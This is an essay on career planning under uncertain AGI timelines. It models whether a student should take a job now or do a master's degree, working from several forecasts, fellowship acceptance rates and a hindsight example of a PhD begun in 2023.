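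Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early AGI deserves extra weight. It separates the probability of each date from the good a person could do if that date turned out to be right. This prevents a common kind of double counting, in which someone raises the probability of early AGI because it would be so serious and then gives it extra weight for the same reason. The commenter on *Broad Timelines* is most persuaded by another objection. If much of the work should go towards improving the long-run future, not only avoiding disaster, people may be able to do more of it when AGI comes late.

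A modest extra weight seems reasonable, because the argument from neglect is sound for anyone who can already do useful work. A weight of 3 or more needs better evidence than anyone has published. The student should also ask what they could do by the end of 2028. If nobody will hire them for safety or policy work without more training, their output in the short cases is close to zero, and extra weight would not make it large.

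### The model on three forecasts

The forecasts from the AI Futures Project, Metaculus and the expert panel give only a few dates each, so running the model on them means filling in the rest. These are the assumptions:

- The window opens in January 2027 and closes when the forecast's own milestone arrives. No window lasts beyond 2066, the end of a 40-year career.
- Where a forecast gives probabilities for two dates, the chance rises evenly between them.
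- For the AI Futures Project, the milestone is AI that can automate all white-collar work. The chance that it arrives in 2027 is 50%, the middle of the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues give for its arrival before 2028. After that, the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every five years. One member of the group, Brendan Halstead, had a tail of this shape in August, when Lifland and colleagues reported his 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.
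- For the general AI question on Metaculus, the chances are 25% by 13 October 2028, 50% by June 2033 and 75% by June 2045. They date from October 2025, and by March 2026 the median on Metaculus was slightly earlier. The remaining 25% falls evenly between June 2045 and the end of 2066.
- For the panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the chances are 20% by the end of 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. These are the approximate overall chances, without the condition that AGI comes this century.

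The weighted columns use Multiplier's factors. Work counts three times as much if the window closes before 2029 and a third as much if it closes after 2036. This stretches the original idea a little, because the blog applied the factors to the dates of decisions.

| Forecast | Start now | Train first | Start now, weighted | Train first, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
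| Metaculus | 11.7 | 13.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Expert panel | 27.3 | 35.5 | 9.7 | 12.3 |

Without weights, the earliest forecast produces a tie. The degree is useless more than half the time under this forecast, but the filled-in tail leaves a 14% chance that the window is still open after 2036, and the gains from training in those cases offset the losses in the others. Within the group's own range, training is slightly better if the chance of the milestone in 2027 is 35% (5.7 units to 5.5), while starting now is slightly better if it is 65% (3.2 to 3.1).

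With the weights, starting now is clearly better under the AI Futures Project's forecast, and the two options become tied under the Metaculus forecast. Training first is better under the panel's forecast with or without them. The pattern is the same if the calculation ends the degree's benefit in 2036 instead of applying weights.

So the student doesn't need to settle every disagreement about AI. If they believe the panel, training is the better choice at any plausible extra weight on early AGI. If they believe the AI Futures Project, even a small extra weight favours the job. If they believe the Metaculus dates, they need to think hard about the weight and about how long the degree will keep helping them.

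Two of the assumptions are especially questionable. The shape of the AI Futures forecast's tail comes from an easier milestone and from a forecast made before the METR report, so the tail may be too long. But the group also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and any chance of a slowdown would lengthen the window.

### The cost of waiting a month

The same arithmetic applies to shorter delays. In the example Rodriguez passes on from Claire Zabel, someone with a 12-month window who takes three months to switch has nine useful months. Waiting a month first reduces that to eight, a loss of about 11%.

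For a window of W months and a switch that takes s months, a one-month delay uses up 1 ÷ (W − s) of the useful time. With the same three-month switch, that is about 5% for a two-year window and less than 2% for a five-year one.

The formula also shows when waiting is worthwhile. Someone might spend the extra month comparing employers or taking a short course. With a 12-month window, that month has to make them at least 12.5% more effective, because they need to do nine months' work in eight. With a five-year window, an improvement of 1.8% is enough. Many people could improve their choice of job by 1.8% with a month of careful research, but a 12.5% improvement is much harder to achieve.

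Zabel's example assumes the short window because her job is to plan for early AGI. A student who thinks a 12-month window is unlikely loses less, on average, by waiting. They may not need to wait, because they can usually apply while still comparing options.

A delay in starting work also favors the degree slightly. If the student needs three months to find and learn the job, starting now produces T − 0.25 units instead of T, and the break-even window falls from 7 years to about 6.4.

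### A window measured in pay

For a student who mainly wants to earn a living, one unit is a year's pay in the job they could start in January. The window closes when employers no longer want people to do that kind of work. The degree also has fees, which the earlier model left out. If they come to half a year's pay, the break-even becomes

T = 1.4(T − 2) − 0.5, or T = 8.25 years.

A 40% rise in pay is a lot to expect from a master's degree. With a 20% rise, the break-even window is 14.5 years.

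This window will probably last longer than the influence window. In Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, the window lasts about four years if AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and takes over half of knowledge-work jobs within three years. Alexander gives each step a 25% chance of happening that fast, so the chance of both is about 6% if they are independent, and higher if faster arrival also means faster adoption. His median dates for the two steps give a window of about 18 years.

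If the student considers windows of 4, 10, 18 and 40 years equally likely, starting now earns an average of 18 years' pay. Training first earns an average of 21.9 years' pay if the degree raises pay by 40%, 18.7 if it raises pay by 20%, and 17.1 if it raises pay by 10%. The degree is worth taking if it raises pay by at least about 16%.

Money earned sooner is also worth more, because the student can save or invest it. If they count each year's pay as worth 3% less than the previous year's, the degree has to raise pay by about 23%. Official figures on graduate pay can help them estimate how much it will raise pay, but those figures describe people who graduated before AI could do much of their work.

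Losing the job doesn't reduce the student's income to zero, since they can look for other work. This doesn't change the comparison if the window closes after graduation and the other work pays the same with or without the degree, because the student earns that pay either way.

The timing does matter if employers stop hiring beginners in 2028 but keep their existing staff. Someone who took the job in January 2027 would still be employed, while a graduate in January 2029 might never get in. If graduates who get in earn 40% more, and those who don't find other work at half the starting salary, a 27% chance of being shut out would cancel the degree's entire benefit. The student should therefore look at the number of junior vacancies in the occupation, because total employment could hold steady for years while those vacancies disappear.

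An average is also less suitable for one person's income than for work on AI safety. If a thousand people try to make AI safer, some will have guessed the date correctly, and the group gets roughly the average result, but the student has only one income. In the four-year case, the degree leaves them 1.7 years' pay worse off, possibly with a loan to repay and little demand for their skills. In the 40-year case, it leaves them 12.7 years' pay better off, but by then they may be comfortable and need the money less. A student with small savings can reasonably decide to take the degree only if it would raise their pay by more than the averages require.

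### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is to treat the median as a deadline. The Metaculus median of June 2033 leaves a window of about six and a half years, below the break-even of seven, so a student who planned around that date would take the job. Under the full Metaculus distribution, however, the job yields 11.7 units and the degree 13.9. The median doesn't reflect how long the window might stay open after 2033, and most of the degree's value comes from those years.

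Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some people now make the same mistake with an early date, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only one possibility. A student who plans for 2027 alone will always reject the degree, because the model then gives it a value of zero. Even the AI Futures Project's forecast, entered into the model as above, doesn't justify that.

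A thesis or part-time work can be useful before graduation, but people in a hurry also tend to count the training years as worthless, and the model does the same to keep the equation simple. If this work produces 0.3 units a year, the break-even window falls from 7 years to 5.5, and the degree comes out modestly ahead on the AI Futures forecast instead of tying. It helps to look at what people on the particular course have produced, since some master's degrees consist almost entirely of lectures and exams.

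People who like studying are more likely to guess the degree's boost too high. The break-even window is very sensitive to that guess:

| Boost from the degree | Break-even window |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years |
| 20% | 12 years |
| 40% | 7 years |
| 60% | 5.3 years |
| 100% | 4 years |

With the four equally likely windows of 1, 4, 10 and 25 years, training is better only if the boost is above about 21%.

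People overestimate the boost partly because they compare a graduate with a beginner. By January 2029, the student could instead have two years' experience in the job. If that experience alone would have raised their output from 1 unit a year to 1.2, a degree that takes them to 1.4 adds only 0.2 a year, and the break-even window is 12 years instead of 7. People already in the field can give a better estimate than the university's brochure. The student could ask a few employers whether in 2029 they would rather hire a new graduate with the master's or someone who had spent the same two years working for them.

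## Planning when forecasts and advice disagree

The calculation works for someone who already trusts one of the forecasts, but the student may not trust any of them. Bond yields and the expert panel point to late dates, while Rodriguez wants people to apply for AI safety jobs before Christmas. The student could plan for the late date investors expect, act on the early date in case it is right, or prepare for several dates.

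### Deferring to the market

People who manage their own savings usually do well to defer to the market. If a company's shares look cheap to an amateur, professionals have probably noticed too and know why. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish present a similar choice about AI. Either investors are right to accept low long-term interest rates and transformative AI is decades away, or they are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can borrow cheaply. On this view, a student with no special knowledge should accept the late date and plan an ordinary career.

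That advice is good only if prices contain information about dates, and traders will add that information only if they can profit from it. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that they mostly can't, because a bet on early AGI pays off too late to be useful (the EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what traders know). A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Investors could still profit if others changed their minds early enough, so these objections weaken the case for deferring to prices but don't refute it.

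The bigger problem is that the bond market gives the student little guidance. The 30-year rate in March was consistent with anything from no chance to about a 45% chance that money stops mattering by 2056. AI could also take over office work without making money worthless.

Deferring to crowds can also lead to haste. In *How do I plan my life*, an undergraduate due to graduate in 2028 was thinking of dropping out, partly because Manifold gave AGI about a 48% chance of arriving before 2028. By spring 2026, the expected year on Manifold's *AGI When?* was 2046. The two figures measure different things, but a student who acted on the current forecast could have left college and regretted it within a year or two.

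Someone who disagrees with the market can bet a little money on their own forecast. A person with $20,000 who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 could spend $4,000 now and leave the rest invested. If AGI doesn't come, they lose what the $4,000 would have become, about $28,000 after 40 years at 5%. That loss is limited, and they can stop spending at any time. Borrowing is more dangerous because they would still owe the debt if AGI came late.

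A student can't spread their bets like an investor, because nobody can take up 20% of a full-time degree place or hold small shares in ten careers and collect the average. But an investor who bets on an early date needs other investors to agree while the winnings are still useful, whereas good safety research helps even if they never do. A person with relevant skills can therefore have good reason to act on an earlier date than market prices imply, even if they couldn't make money by betting on it.

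### Acting on the early date as insurance

People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and the same reasoning can apply to AGI. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as normal just because experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet. The argument for planning a career around Todd's earliest scenario is similar, with the career serving as insurance in case AGI arrives when the world is least prepared.

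House insurance costs a small fraction of the house's value and pays out if there is a fire. A student who withdraws from a degree in case AGI comes early gives up much more, and it helps only if AGI does come early and someone gives them useful work in time. Suppose the student thinks there is a 30% chance that the window for useful work closes before 2029 and a 10% chance of getting a useful safety job soon. If the two are independent, there is only a 3% chance that both happen and withdrawing now helps.

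But the student can apply for jobs over some evenings and weekends, and needs to give up the degree place only if an offer arrives. The insurance argument is therefore a good reason to apply this month, but not to turn down the degree before hearing back.

Ord agrees that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early AGI. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against this, and may have started betting on it, though he isn't sure because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. If he is right, a newcomer who copies them adds less than you would expect from the claim that few people are prepared.

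The argument also depends on what the student wants. Someone replying to a student on *less wronger numb89's shortform* suggests deciding about university based on the futures where that choice matters more. For an ordinary career, those are mostly the ones where transformative AI arrives late. If civilisation collapses in three years, skipping university gains the student little, but if it doesn't, the degree could affect 40 years of pay. For someone who can already do useful safety work, the futures where AI arrives early may matter more.

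Seniority is also more valuable if transformative AI arrives late, and employers' comments support this. In late 2025 MATS, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors, which leads organisations to hire people who need little supervision. But they also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. The student would graduate during that period, so a degree that leads only to a junior job may not give them the seniority that employers want.

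### What a false alarm costs

*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into the field. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Seven came to feel they couldn't keep going. Most of the 18 had come forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so they may have had more trouble than the average applicant.

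*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes one failed career switch. The writer, a software developer in Canada, burned out and took a master's to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. They won scholarships, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises and did a government internship. They then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organisations linked to the International AI Safety Report, but got no interviews. They stopped a year after the internship ended because they no longer had the energy to continue.

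The writer enjoyed being good at something again and doesn't expect to regret trying, but does regret assuming that a clear need meant there would be jobs. The student can avoid that mistake by reading job advertisements before paying any fees and counting how many they could apply for with the degree and no other experience.

False alarms can also damage people's credibility. Ord expects that if transformative AI doesn't arrive in 2027, the public will dismiss people who talked about that date, even those who called it only a possibility. Similarly, a student who tells parents, a supervisor and an employer that nothing after 2028 is worth planning for could lose credibility with them and still need their help in 2030.

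### The odds of getting in

Research fellowships are a common way into AI safety, but they reject nearly all applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives unusually full figures for its summer programme, which received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers (5.7%). People could apply to several tracks, so the counts for different tracks overlap.

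| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on AI models | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* points out that an applicant's chance may be much higher than the average. Applying to several programmes also helps. Ten applications with a 4% chance each would give a 34% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because the same gap in a CV counts against an applicant at every programme. *Talent Constraints* notes that even similar programmes can have different criteria, so one rejection is weak evidence about how the next application will go.

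A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. About 80% of people who attended MATS before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but MATS is one of the most prestigious programmes. *Talent Constraints* projects that 2,000–2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026 alone, and they will face the same shortage of senior supervisors. The field has more trouble finding research managers, heads of operations, security specialists and people who understand both technology and policy.

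Experienced people from other fields could fill some of these posts, and Todd told 80,000 Hours that it is quite possible to move into communications, operations or policy in a couple of months. The interviews in *New talent* suggest that it often takes longer. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The shortest window Rodriguez describes is 12 months, so a hiring process that long would leave four months for the work.

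### Preparing for a range of dates

Ord suggests planning for many possible dates at once. He counts AI as transformative if it doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals that people don't want). His median forecast for its arrival is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

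Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range: informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident that one camp is right, and the forecasters themselves are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have ignored a 65% chance that it would happen at another time. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier now, but the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 still leaves a 35–65% chance that it comes later.

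Slow projects can still be worthwhile when timelines are very uncertain. Ord's examples are writing a book, founding an organisation, completing a PhD and making a major career change. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The student can repeat this calculation for other forecasts, using the probabilities from the break-even model and the milestone each forecast uses.

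| Forecast | Chance that a five-year project started in January 2027 pays off in time |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 29% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 58% |
| Ord | 80% |
| Expert panel | 92% |

The calculation comes out better for a book than for a degree, because a book can do much of its good soon after people read it, while a degree's benefits come gradually over a career and so need a longer window. Ord also accepts that work done now may count for more because few people are doing it. Overall, he guesses that if an option looked best before considering AI and takes five to ten years to produce its benefits, it would still be best about half the time.

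Planning for late dates also affects what to learn. By 2035 the leading AI companies and the core technology could be different, and the political mood very different. Ord therefore suggests giving less weight to approaches that depend on today's details. For the student, this favours a course in statistics or public law over one on how to use a current AI product.

In a post about the November forecasts, Zvi writes that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence can't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes superintelligence will arrive then and has no fallback. Resigning in January with two months' savings and no job offer would fail this test, and so would starting a six-year PhD with nothing to show before the thesis.

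One person can't prepare equally well for 2028 and 2045, but a group can divide the work. Todd suggests that established people concentrate on early dates and younger people on somewhat later ones. If everyone prepared for 2028, few people would spend the next decade becoming senior enough to help in 2038. But this plan relies on experienced people moving quickly, and the hiring evidence shows that many can't. A young person who is offered useful work therefore shouldn't turn it down just because established people are supposed to cover the early dates.

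Nobody will assign the student a date to plan for, either. In the comments on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), a reader wanted the AI safety community to estimate how many of its members should do PhDs. The adviser who wrote the post replied that deciding such shares centrally is usually a poor way to allocate people. Someone who mainly wants an income also gains nothing when strangers prepare for other dates, but a couple who share a budget could spread the risk by having one train while the other works.

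### A plan the student can change

The student can keep their options open by applying for jobs and fellowships now and asking the university whether it would hold the place for a year. If they get an offer and the university agrees, they can defer the degree. If they get no offer, they can start in January as planned, having lost only the time they spent applying.

Dropping out of a degree is usually harder to undo than delaying it. *Should you do a PhD?* says that people can generally wait as long as they like before starting one, but the writer suspects, but isn't sure, that those who drop out rarely get a second chance. An enrolled student should therefore ask about a leave of absence, which keeps open the option of returning, before withdrawing. The writer of *I dropped out of my PhD* took leave to join a start-up and could in theory go back, though they don't plan to. The student should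 get the terms of any leave in writing, including what happens to their funding and any visa.

A shorter course can also be the best option. By the earlier break-even calculation, a one-year course that makes the student 25% more effective beats both taking the job and doing the two-year degree if the window lasts between 5 and about 10 years.

A short project can show a student whether the work suits them. *Policy career planning* recommends many small experiments, including retrying things that failed before, because an idea that officials ignored in 2024 may interest them now. Working with someone established in the field helps. The hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted a recommendation from a known colleague more than credentials or publications, and some wanted four-week work trials. A month of supervised work could therefore teach the student something and earn them a reference.

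Savings make this planning easier. *Stop applying and get to work* advises people who keep getting rejected to start working independently, but only if they can motivate themselves and have enough money. A commenter on another copy of the post, *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, suggests saving enough to live on for more than three years, with the last year set aside for finding a new income. At $2,500 a month, that is at least $90,000. The commenter advises people with less to do projects alongside a paid job, and doesn't recommend independent work as a first job.

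Someone who expects early AGI might reasonably put less into a pension, but they should still build up an emergency fund. A pension is worth much less if AGI comes early, while savings for the next three years are useful under nearly every forecast.

Finally, the student should write down now what would change the plan. Zvi thinks many forecasters should have changed their dates months before the METR report came out. A written list makes it harder to explain evidence away, and it also means the student doesn't have to reconsider their life after every headline. The thresholds here are only examples:

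| What to check | Result that would change the plan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Job and fellowship applications | An offer of useful work | Defer the degree or take leave |
| Junior vacancies in the chosen occupation | Down by a third in a year | Look for a job before graduating |
| Real tasks that AI completes reliably at AI companies | From minutes to a full working day | Shorten the training |
| Laws and agreements | A binding slowdown of AI | Consider longer training |
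| Interviews | None after 30 applications | Stop searching full-time and gain experience elsewhere |

The list leaves out the Metaculus median because it has swung recently. Interviews are included because they are more informative than rejections. The career changer in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* received 50 rejections, but also had eight interviews with five organisations after 27 applications in the first four months of 2025, which was a good reason to continue. The Canadian developer had no interviews and could have used a rule like this to stop earlier.

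### The same steps for a PhD begun in 2023

We can try these steps on a student who began a five-year PhD in autumn 2023 and hoped to influence AI. Early that year, the Metaculus forecast quoted in the 2023 PhD post had a median AGI arrival date of July 2027, more than a year before the student would finish. It gave a 25% chance of AGI before August 2024 and an 11% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive before 2050. Taken literally, it implied that the student had a slightly more than 41% chance of graduating before AGI.

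Someone who deferred to forecasters would therefore have had a reason not to start. Someone who deferred to the bond market instead would have had a reason to ignore AI, because real interest rates were low. Anyone who treated the early date as certain would have ruled out training that took longer than about a year and a half.

Under the steps above, the student would first have applied for jobs. The adviser also recommended this, saying that many careers in the field don't require a PhD. If no offer had come and the student had started a PhD, they would have chosen short projects related to AI, because a PhD student can produce useful work long before the thesis. The adviser cited Collin Burns, who produced a notable paper in the second year of a PhD. University research has limits, however. The former PhD student who wrote *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* often gave up on experiments for lack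 of computing power.

AGI had not arrived by the end of August 2024. That alone would have raised the student's chance of graduating before AGI arrives to about 41 ÷ 75, or 55%. By the end of 2026, the same forecast, adjusted only for AGI not having arrived, would give about 77%. But there has been other news, and the METR report and the AI Futures Project's new dates are the kind of evidence that should prompt a review.

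The student now has about 21 months left. 80,000 Hours warns against staying in a field only because of the time already spent, so the three years they have put in aren't on their own a reason to stay. The choice depends on what they could do in the next 21 months with and without the PhD. They could ask their supervisor whether their existing papers would support a thesis by the end of 2027, use those papers as evidence when applying for jobs, and take leave if they get an offer. They are also closer to what employers want than they were in 2023, because they now have research to show.

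In hindsight, having a job offer mattered more than the forecast. Someone who got a safety job in 2023 instead of doing the PhD would now have more than three years of experience and would probably be better placed than the PhD student, but a person who turned down the PhD and then found no job could have ended up like the Canadian developer.

In hindsight, the example favors patience, because AGI didn't arrive in 2024 or 2025. If it had, the student would have had only a year or two of research to contribute. And if the PhD had been on a subject unrelated to AI, three years without AGI would have added little to the student's influence over AI, even though the forecast was too early.
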